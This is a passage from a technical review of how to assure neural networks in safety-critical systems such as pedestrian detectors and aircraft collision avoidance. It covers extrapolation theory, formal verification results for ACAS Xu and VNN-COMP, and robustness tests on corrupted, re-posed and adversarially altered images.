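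The convex hull result does not help with unfamiliar conditions, because the test images, though new, came from the same collections as the training images. Images of a pedestrian at noon and a pedestrian in a snowstorm both fall outside the hull of a daylight training set, so an assessor cannot use the hull to decide which image is a concern. The hull can also mislead by including unrealistic images. The pixel-by-pixel average of two training photographs of streets lies inside the hull by definition, but it is a double exposure that no working camera would produce. The density definition that Nabney and colleagues preferred is more useful for safety.

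### How a network continues beyond its data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, defined extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution, the region where training examples can occur. They studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLU), a common type of unit that outputs either zero or the weighted sum of its inputs. With one input, such a network computes a chain of straight segments. Training places the bends to fit the data, and beyond the last bend the line stays straight indefinitely.

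Every ReLU network must become straight eventually, because it has a finite number of units and so a finite number of bends. Xu and colleagues proved that this happens quickly. Start at the origin and move a distance t in some direction v. Their first theorem states that, for any further step h > 0,

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β_v as t → ∞,

where β_v is a constant slope for that direction. The slope comes within ε of β_v once t is of the order of 1/ε. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error in what theorists call the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and training proceeds in infinitely small steps. Real networks satisfy none of this exactly. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, however, straight lines fitted the outputs just beyond the data almost perfectly, with R² above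 0.99.

As an idealised example, suppose a ReLU network fits y = x² perfectly for x between −1 and 1. The curve has slope 2 at x = 1, and beyond that point the network continues along the tangent, y = 2x − 1. At x = 3 it gives 5, whereas the true value is 9.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so x could be a car's speed in units of 50 km/h. The figures below are for a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared.

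| Speed | True braking distance | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 14 m |
| 70 km/h | 27 m | 25 m |
| 100 km/h | 55 m | 41 m |
| 150 km/h | 124 m | 69 m |

The network underestimates the distance at every speed above 50 km/h, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Neither testing below 50 km/h nor adding training data from that range would reveal the problem.

Networks with other units fail differently outside the training range. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on x² between −3 and 3. At x = 200, a network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in language models, returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A network of S-shaped units levelled off near 20 on one side of the training range and 23 on the other. All these networks fitted the training range closely.

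The second main theorem of Xu and colleagues covers a favourable case, in which the target is linear, g(x) = β·x, and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Under the same idealised assumptions, the network's outputs then approach the correct values everywhere as the number of examples grows. When the experimenters held one input constant in the training data or kept some inputs to a single sign, the error outside the data was much larger, even though the target was still linear.

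Xu and colleagues connect this to combinations missing from real data, such as when camels appear only in deserts. In the zebra-crossing example, people and stripes almost always appear together, so the data leave the network's response to a person without stripes largely undetermined. Varying each condition independently would help, but the theorem would not apply even to perfectly varied data, because pedestrian detection is far from a linear function of pixel values.

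Engineers can sometimes make a target linear. If the developers of the braking network supplied the square of the speed as its input, the network's straight-line extrapolation would be correct. Xu and colleagues found the same with graph neural networks, which process objects and the links between them. These networks could find shortest paths in larger graphs than they had trained on when their designers had built in the right non-linear step. Both approaches require someone to know the form of the answer beforehand, and the lack of such knowledge was a main reason for using a network.

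### Confidence far from the data

A monitor could reject outputs in which the network has little confidence, provided that confidence falls when the input is unfamiliar. For ReLU classifiers there is a mathematical reason to expect the opposite. Such a classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with a formula called softmax. With two classes, "person" and "nobody", and scores s₁ and s₂, the probability of a person is

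p = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))).

Far from the training data, both scores change linearly with distance t, so their difference is a + bt. The reported probability of a person, p, therefore rises towards 1 if b is positive and falls towards 0 if b is negative. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, p is 62 per cent at distance 1, 99.3 per cent at distance 10 and 99.995 per cent at distance 20, even though the input contains no more evidence of a person at distance 20 than at distance 1.

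Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that, for any number of classes, the network's confidence in some class tends to 1 as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. The proof requires that no two classes have scores with identical slopes, a condition they expect practically every trained network to meet. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by a constant, does not prevent this overconfidence. Dividing by two only doubles the distance at which the network reaches a given confidence. A rule that rejects uncertain outputs does not catch these cases either.

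Some learned classifiers do not become overconfident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each unit's response fades as the input moves away from a stored example. Hein and colleagues showed that such a network assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. ReLU networks are overconfident because they continue in straight lines beyond the data, not simply because they learn from examples.

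The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* found a different tendency.

That 2023 paper reports that as inputs move away from the training distribution, a network's predictions often converge to a constant close to the best prediction the network could make without using the input. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to the type of network. Many image networks rescale their internal values at each layer, which stops those values from growing. The predictions of a network with few inputs, an unbounded output and no rescaling instead continue in a straight line.

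Falling back on a constant is not necessarily safer. If 2 per cent of a detector's training examples contained a person, its best constant answer would be a 2 per cent chance of a person, and the braking system would treat that as an empty road. Questar's tendency to classify unfamiliar recordings as "wakefulness" looks similar, though nobody established the cause. Rocha and colleagues consider a plausible constant more dangerous in some respects than an output far outside the normal range, because it arouses less suspicion.

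Comparing several networks does not solve the problem either. Rocha and colleagues trained a group of ordinary ReLU networks on a function that falls with the square of distance from a centre, then tested them at distances outside the training range. The average error was 2.42, but the networks' disagreement with one another was only 9 per cent of that. They made similar errors because they all continued in much the same straight line. Experiments are needed to determine whether a separate detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

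### Bounding the error in new conditions

An assessor would like a limit on how much worse a network can become when conditions change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the best-known one. Let S be the conditions that supplied the training data and T the conditions of use. For a classifier h with two possible outputs, chosen from a family H,

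E_T(h) ≤ E_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ,

where E_S and E_T are its true error rates in the two conditions.

The distance d(S, T) measures how much the rate at which two classifiers in the family give different answers can change between S and T. It is twice the largest change that any pair produces, so it lies between 0 and 2. Suppose that two detectors in the family agree on every daylight image (S) and disagree on every night image (T). Daylight data cannot show which of them is right at night. In this case d is 2 and the bound exceeds 1, which makes it useless.

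The joint-error term λ is the smallest E_S + E_T that any single classifier in the family can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well in both conditions, so training in one cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the other. People can recognise pedestrians by day and by night, so λ may well be small for a large network, but this is a judgement made without measuring λ.

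Ben-David and colleagues showed how to estimate this kind of distance from unlabelled images. Developers train a classifier to tell images of S from images of T. If the best classifier misclassifies a fraction e_S of the first set and e_T of the second, the estimate is 2(1 − e_S − e_T). Half the distance would be as small as 0.01 only if the best classifier got about 49.5 per cent of each set wrong, when guessing gives 50 per cent. A classifier can tell day images from night images by average brightness alone, so the estimated distance between them would be much larger.

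Several obstacles stand between this bound and a safety case:

- Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most families. A merely good one makes more mistakes, so the two conditions look closer than they are and the estimate errs on the unsafe side.
- Large networks are too flexible. Zhang and colleagues found that they can fit random labels, so one could train two networks to agree on every daylight image in a sample and disagree on every night image. The estimated distance would then be 2, and it would be 2 even if the second sample also showed daylight.
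- The full bound includes a penalty for estimating d from samples. For a family with a VC dimension of one million, it takes hundreds of millions of unlabelled images from each condition to bring the penalty below 1.
- Estimating λ requires labelled images from the conditions of use. An assessor who had enough of those could measure the error rate directly with Hoeffding's inequality.

The bound also requires samples from T, which nobody has for unforeseen conditions. It mainly helps explain what must be true for a network to work in new conditions, but it does not give an assessor a practical way to check this.

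A network with a large error bound will not necessarily fail. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) argues that bounds which add a penalty for the distance between distributions are often far too pessimistic. If each of d inputs ranges over a slightly wider interval than in training, one common measure of distance grows with √d, so the penalty for 1,024 inputs is 32 times as large as for one. More training data reduces the error on familiar inputs but not this penalty. In the paper's experiments, however, the error on unfamiliar inputs also kept falling as training data was added.

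### Guarantees for smooth functions

Adcock and colleagues replaced the penalty with an assumption that the target function is holomorphic, which means that it equals a convergent power series around every point, even when its inputs are complex numbers. This is a much stronger condition than having no jumps or corners. The values of a holomorphic function in one small region determine its values everywhere the function extends, which is why extrapolation is possible.

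In their setting, every input ranges from −1 to 1 during training, with the examples spread evenly over that box. In use, the inputs may come from anywhere in a wider box, under any distribution. In the simplest case every input ranges from −ω to ω, and the condition is

ω + √(ω² − 1) < (1 + s)^(p/(2 − p)),

where s measures the smoothness of the target and p is a number between 0 and 1. If the condition holds, then with high probability the greatest error anywhere in the wider box falls roughly as m^(1 − 1/p), where m is the number of training examples. (With infinitely many inputs, the target must also depend less and less on the later ones.) A smaller p means faster learning but a smaller box.

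One of their test functions has 32 inputs and a smoothness s of about 1.24. The guaranteed error falls roughly as 1/m only if the wider box extends no more than about 4 per cent beyond the training range. At 15 per cent, the guarantee weakens to m^(−1/4), so cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many examples. At 34 per cent, there is no guarantee. In practice, their polynomial method still improved with more data at 80 per cent, so the condition seems stricter than necessary.

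This is consistent with the x² example. A polynomial method fitted to x² between −1 and 1 would recover the formula and give 9 at x = 3. The networks in the guarantee approximate polynomials, and Adcock and colleagues constructed them by hand, restricting most of their weights to particular values. The construction also requires developers to know the size of the wider box beforehand.

Further experiments tested ordinary trained networks on standard engineering formulas, including the weight of an aircraft wing (ten inputs), the behaviour of an electrical circuit (six) and the motion of a piston (seven). The error outside the training range fell as the number of training examples, m, grew, but more slowly than the error inside it. For the circuit, the error fell as m^(−0.40) inside the range and as m^(−0.19) for inputs up to 30 per cent beyond it. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes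 about 300 times as many training examples for inputs inside the range and about 180,000 times as many for those beyond it. The networks also worked on some equations of fluid flow when the test inputs were much rougher than the training inputs, although improvement was slow in the most extreme cases.

These results matter for components that stand in for known physics, such as the engine controller. Perception tasks do not meet the assumptions. A pedestrian detector should output 0 for every image in some regions of the input space and 1 for every image in others. A holomorphic function that is 0 throughout even a small region is 0 everywhere, so no holomorphic function can give both answers. The probability that a person is present might vary more smoothly than the yes-or-no answer, but nobody has shown that it varies smoothly enough to meet the assumptions, and a person can disappear behind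 the edge of a lorry from one image to the next.

The training assumption also fails. If each pixel ranges from black to white, the box contains every possible image, including those taken at night or in snow. The guarantee would cover them if the developers had drawn their examples evenly from the box, but photographs are far from an even sample of it. For images, unfamiliar conditions are mostly new combinations of ordinary pixel values, so a theorem about values beyond their usual range does not apply to them.

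### Exactness as a criterion

Rocha and colleagues propose that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes with a representation that has the same structure as the process that generated the data. An approximation fitted to examples may be very accurate near them, but this does not guarantee that it will be accurate elsewhere.

To predict correctly outside the training data, a system must be able to represent the process that generated the data exactly, and the data must determine which of the possible representations is correct. A ReLU network can represent the function |x|, which consists of two straight lines. If the training data include the corner, the network can continue both lines correctly to any distance. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the data cover only three of them, it has no basis for producing the other forty-seven.

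In one experiment, networks were trained to predict the function sin(x² + y²) using 1,200 points between 1 and 2.2 units from the centre, then tested between 2.2 and 4 units. A program that searches through formulas built from a fixed list of operations recovered the function exactly. Because a sine wave repeats, that formula linked 56.3 per cent of the test points to values already covered by the training data. At those points the formula was correct to about 16 decimal places. A group of six networks had an average error of 4.43, although the true function stays between −1 and 1.

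The points for which the training data determined an answer were, on average, further from that data than the others. A monitor that rejected inputs by distance would therefore have rejected many of them. But the search succeeded only because the experimenters had included sine among its operations. When they removed it, the program returned a wrong formula, though its much poorer fit to the training data was a warning sign.

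Rocha and colleagues' criterion is a persuasive account of exact extrapolation, but it is stricter than safety requires, because an integrity level does not demand exactness. A detector that relied on approximations could be accurate enough in snow, and Rocha and colleagues accept that high accuracy on a particular shift would not refute their criterion. Laboratory tests are needed to measure how accurate networks are after such shifts. Also, no one has a formula for the appearance of pedestrians to compare with a detector's internal representation.

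The criterion is more useful for examining a system's design. Rocha and colleagues point out that a computed quantity is limited by every fitted component used to compute it, and by no others. In an emergency braking system, engineers can calculate braking distance from measured speed with a physical formula that remains valid at 150 km/h. But if a network estimates the distance to the pedestrian from an image, the decision to brake still depends on how the network responds to that image.

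## Proofs about a single trained network

Nobody can usefully bound a detector's errors in new conditions, but an assessor can ask narrower questions about the one network that will go into the car. Once training ends, its weights no longer change, so the network is a definite formula and mathematicians can prove statements about it. Formal verification means proving that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. For a network f, the property has the form

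for every x in X, f(x) is in Y,

where X is the set of inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. Finding one refutes the property, and showing that none exists proves it. Often the verifier runs out of time before it can do either.

A proof covers all of X, including inputs nobody has seen, whereas testing covers only part of X. A proof also does not need the closed-world assumption, because the property does not involve a probability distribution.

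### What verifiers prove

Much of the research concerns local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if no change within that distance alters the class:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then class(x′) = class(x).

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With ε = 2/255, each value can move by up to two of its 256 levels in either direction, which gives as many as 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, images around a single photograph. That is too many to test, but a proof can cover them all. Researchers want such proofs, called robustness certificates, because tiny changes chosen by an adversary can make a network misclassify an image. A certificate shows that the network assigns the same class to all these images, but not that the class is correct. If a detector misses the pedestrian in the original image, a certificate guarantees that it also misses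 her in every neighbouring image.

Safety properties can also cover a whole region of inputs. For a network that steers an aircraft, X might contain every situation in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and Y might contain only commands to turn. Engineers can write down this X because the inputs are named quantities such as distance and speed.

### Interval arithmetic and its limits

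The simplest way to prove a property is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units,

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

Let x₁ lie in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. Then x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.5, 0.9] and x₁ − x₂ in [0.1, 0.5]. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the first minus the second lies in [0.5 − 0.5, 0.9 − 0.1] = [0, 0.8].

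The true range is smaller. Since both sums are positive, f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies in [0.2, 0.6]. If safety requires f to be at least 0.1, the network is safe, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it because its lower bound is 0. To reach that bound, x₁ would have to be 0.4 in the first unit and 0.6 in the second at the same time. The method is sound, meaning it never proves a false property, but it can fail to prove a true one.

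Smaller ranges give tighter bounds. If the verifier halves the range of x₁ and treats each half separately, it gets [0.1, 0.7] both times, which is just enough. But halving the range of every input produces 4 boxes for two inputs, 32 for five, and 2³⁰⁷² for the photograph. Most leading verifiers instead carry formulas through the network, so that x₁ can cancel out.

Exact methods split on the units rather than the inputs. Suppose x₂ can go up to 0.5. Now x₁ − x₂ may be negative, and the second unit may output zero. The verifier considers the two cases separately:

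- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then f = 2x₂, which lies in [0.2, 1.0].
- If x₁ < x₂, then f = x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.0.

Each case contains only linear equations and inequalities, which a standard technique called linear programming can solve exactly. Together, the cases show that f is never below 0.2. But each unit whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

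Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, avoids most of the splits. It starts with a trial solution that may break the rule for some units, repairs those units one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the ranges of other units. They often found that splitting about a tenth of the units settled the signs of the rest.

### ACAS Xu: from a table to 45 networks

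The best-known application of verification is to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its output is either "clear of conflict" or an instruction to turn left or right, weakly (1.5 degrees a second) or strongly (3 degrees a second). Its designers computed the best output for each situation in advance and stored them all in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for existing avionics. Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that these performed as well as the table in simulation.

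The final version had 45 networks, which together needed less than three megabytes. The previous command and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the two speeds. A table could handle this many inputs, but the networks were attractive because they took less memory. The developers could also look up the right answer at every point on the table's grid, although the networks give outputs between those points too.

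Earlier certification work used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a faulty command in an encounter that was not simulated. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties, including the six below.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are better) | Proved for 41 networks, unresolved for 4 | 110 hours |
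| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Unresolved for the 1 network tested | Time limit reached |
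| Large vertical separation, previous command "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | Refuted for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

Checking all ten properties took about ten days of computing, not counting the queries that reached the time limit. The last refutation exposed a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 refutations in the second row arose because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous command. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the property was too strict.

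Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five points for one network. Proofs took far longer for larger neighbourhoods. For one of these points, a proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and 4 hours for 0.1.

### Collisions despite the proofs

Most of these properties are open-loop, meaning that they concern a single output of a single network. Avoiding a collision depends on a series of commands and on how the aircraft moves in response. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other with no vertical separation. They made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every command immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

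Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to a network, so they only had to run the networks on a finite set of inputs. They then worked backwards from every possible collision, one second at a time, to find which earlier situations could have led to it. A chain of these situations that reached back beyond 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres), where the system is inactive, meant that an encounter could start normally and end in a collision.

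The first grid spacing gave 1,267,200 groups of collision states to check. The search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that ended in a collision, and the same encounter also ended in a collision with the original networks and no rounding. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get away in time. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying case, a faster intruder approached from behind while the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turned the aircraft back into it.

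Neither case contradicts the proofs in the table. The open-loop properties were true but did not guarantee safety, because a network can correctly command a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and still produce a sequence of turns that ends in a collision.

Bak and Tran proved the system safe when the aircraft carrying it flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It applies to the version with rounded inputs and checks for collisions only once a second. At a slightly lower speed, 964 feet a second, the search again found a collision when the system used the original networks.

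Simulation would probably have missed such cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters. A batch averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same height, but 0.07 when one was climbing or descending towards the other. In 150 million encounters at the same height, the own aircraft was never flying faster than 452 feet a second in a collision, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet a second.

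### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. Their developers have compared them every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) records that the networks and properties became larger and more complex each year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on six of the competition's problem sets.

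| Network | Weights | Input values | What may vary | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Flight situation, within a region | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Sensor readings, within stated ranges | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifiers of small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Every pixel, slightly | 127 | 33 | 40 |
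| Classifier of larger photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | Every pixel, by 1 to 15 units | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel, by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of weights evidently does not predict well how hard a proof will be. The type of network and the size of the input set matter too, and VGG-16 was manageable partly because some of its properties let only one pixel change. The percentages do not apply to ordinary images, because the organisers of several sets had removed the easiest images beforehand. The traffic-sign result is still a warning, because α,β-CROWN proved no robustness properties for any of the three classifiers, although two of them were more than 95 per cent accurate on German signs.

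The problem closest to pedestrian detection used a much reduced version of the object detector YOLO on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property required at least one of the detector's boxes to keep identifying the same object after any small change to the image. The winning tool proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

Developers can also train networks to make proofs easier, but this usually lowers the networks' accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove local robustness. Ladner and colleagues report this measure for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10.

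| Change allowed to each pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network was 89 per cent accurate on the same photographs. The certified figures also took considerable computing, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a program and may contain bugs. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while the winner reported 123. Nobody knows the correct answers, and the set's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so this set can rarely expose a false proof. Other sets in the competition have answers known in advance, and even α,β-CROWN received a penalty on one of these. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months, mainly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, received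 no penalties.

Rounding is another weakness. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the installed network calculates with a limited number of digits, so it may violate a proven property when its output is close to the property's boundary. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, so that an assessor would not have to trust the verifier.

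### Why proofs help least with novel inputs

For ACAS Xu, proof can handle novel inputs very well. If X contains every combination of distance, angle and speed within the operating limits, the proof covers them all, including those absent from training.

A pedestrian detector needs a similar property: it must report a pedestrian in every image that shows one. Proving this would require a formula for the set of images that show a pedestrian. Nobody can write that formula, which would itself be a pedestrian detector. Engineers use a network because they lack this specification, and without it they cannot prove the network's most important property.

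Researchers instead define X as the neighbourhood of an image they already have. One VNN-COMP problem concerns indoor scenes from a camera that moves by up to a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 50 km/h travels about 46 centimetres between images, some 46,000 times as far. Even for the camera's tiny movement, the winning tool refuted 6 of 100 properties. The counterexamples may not be real views, because X allows each pixel to vary separately and so includes images that no camera position would produce.

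A car could in principle seek a certificate for each new image, but it has only a thirtieth of a second per image, and a certificate would not show that the detector was right. Katz and colleagues also defined a global form of robustness, which limits how much the outputs can differ between any two nearby inputs. They could prove it only for small networks, and it does not show that the outputs are correct either.

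A more promising approach describes the images with a second network that generates them. In one set of problems, the generator turns five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings, into a picture of a car ahead. Another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. X now has five dimensions instead of thousands, much as the manifold hypothesis would suggest, and includes pictures that nobody has taken. The winning tool proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12.

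Such a proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce, and the generator also learned from examples. If none of those examples showed a person on crutches in heavy rain, the generator may never produce such a picture, and the proof would then not cover that case.

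## Laboratory tests on changed and unfamiliar inputs

Neither theory nor proof gives a pedestrian detector's error rate in snow, but experimenters can change a trained network's inputs in a known way and count the errors. Most of these experiments use classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Such a classifier names the main object in a photograph, which is a different task from finding people in a street. Its error rates therefore do not apply to a car's pedestrian detector, though the detector may well fail in similar ways.

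### A rebuilt test set

The mildest change is to collect the test set again in the same way. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, using the same sources and labelling instructions as the originals. They then ran a decade's worth of classifiers on the old and new sets.

| Test set | Classifier | Accuracy on original set | Accuracy on new set |
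|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best available | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best available | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet with 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every classifier did worse on the new images, by more than the sampling error of about one percentage point on 10,000 images. The newest networks generally lost less accuracy than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. If researchers had tuned their networks to the old test images over the years, the newest should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder than the old ones. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

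The researchers tried to satisfy the closed-world assumption and did not change the weather, the camera or the country. They still fell short of it by enough to raise the best CIFAR-10 network's error rate from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent. Test-set bounds rest on that assumption, which is evidently hard to meet even when researchers try.

### Graded damage to images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, changed the images themselves. Their program applied 15 kinds of damage, each at five severities, to ImageNet's test photographs. The damage included noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, pixelation and heavy file compression. The networks had trained only on clean photographs. For each kind of damage c, a network's score is

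CE = 100 × Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where E(s, c) is its error rate at severity s. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

ResNet-50, a network from 2015, made 45 per cent fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs (23.9 against 43.5 per cent), but only about 23 per cent fewer on damaged ones. Its errors on damaged photographs averaged 76.7 per cent of AlexNet's, with figures of 57 per cent for changes of brightness, 66 for fog, 78 for snow and 89 for the blur of frosted glass. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much the damage added to each network's error rate, and by that measure the newer networks had not improved on AlexNet. Training on damaged images may not be enough to solve the problem, because earlier experiments that they review found that training on one kind of blur did not prepare a network for others. A detector trained on simulated snow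 may therefore still do badly with a frosted lens.

They also made short sequences of more than 30 nearly identical images, such as one in which the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, and counted how often a network's answer changed from one image to the next. They found the networks surprisingly unstable. Kurd and Kelly's criterion for the learned function was meant to exclude this kind of fluctuating output.

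Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, objected to the common description of neural networks as brittle. In Lohn's view, they do not work well even within their bounds, because they make far too many errors on ordinary images to meet the standards for critical systems. To test whether they fail readily outside those bounds, Lohn degraded 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, each at ten strengths, and ran five standard networks on the results.

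Accuracy mostly fell gradually. As blur increased, it declined roughly linearly, then levelled off well above chance. Accuracy fell faster under some kinds of damage, and the shape of the decline varied between networks. Small scattered patches resembling snowflakes reduced accuracy more than one large patch hiding the same area. The Inception network performed poorly on brightened and darkened images, while two VGG networks were fairly stable on both.

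A gradual decline would help engineers, because a car could slow down as heavier rain makes its detector worse. But Lohn's curves are averages over 1,000 photographs. An average can decline gradually even if each answer changes abruptly from right to wrong, as long as different photographs fail at different strengths of distortion. The curves therefore support a claim about how the error rate grows as the weather worsens, but they don't show that detection of a particular pedestrian will worsen gradually.

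### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

Blur and snow hide information, so some loss of accuracy is inevitable. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, changed the angle and position of objects, which hides much less. They bought detailed three-dimensional computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus, a fire engine and a traffic light, and rendered images of them. In 36 ordinary views of each object, the Inception-v3 classifier was right 83 per cent of the time, slightly better than on real ImageNet photographs. They then turned the objects to random angles and moved them to random positions in front of the camera. For the median object, the classifier was right in 3.09 per cent of these poses.

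Because the angles and positions were random, the 3.09 per cent is a share of all possible poses, including buses standing on their front ends and objects so far away that they look tiny. The correct answers came mostly from objects near the camera. An assessor would want each pose weighted by how often it occurs on a road. Overturned vehicles do occur, though, and the experimenters found real photographs on the internet that the network also misclassified. Even a turn of 8 to 10 degrees could change a correct answer into a wrong one.

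The experimenters added images of misclassified poses to the training data, but the retrained network did not generalise well to other objects of the same class, such as a different model of bus. They also tested other networks on the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified. AlexNet failed on 99.9 per cent of them, ResNet-50 on 99.4 per cent, and YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection of photographs, on 75.5 per cent. Shared errors like these reduce the benefit of adding a second detector. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases, but if they err on the same images, the rate remains one in 100.

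### The worst small change

All of these tests make changes without regard to the particular network. An adversary can instead search for the change that does most harm. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the search as a minimisation. For an image x and a wrong label l, find the smallest change r such that

f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel of x + r still within its permitted range. They could find a tiny change of this kind for every image they tried. For AlexNet it averaged less than two of the 256 brightness levels per pixel, and they made the network label a whole series of different photographs "ostrich". They called these images adversarial examples.

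Random changes are far less harmful than changes chosen to cause errors. For one small classifier of handwritten digits, such chosen changes, with an average size of 0.058 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1), made every answer wrong. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 made 5 per cent of answers wrong.

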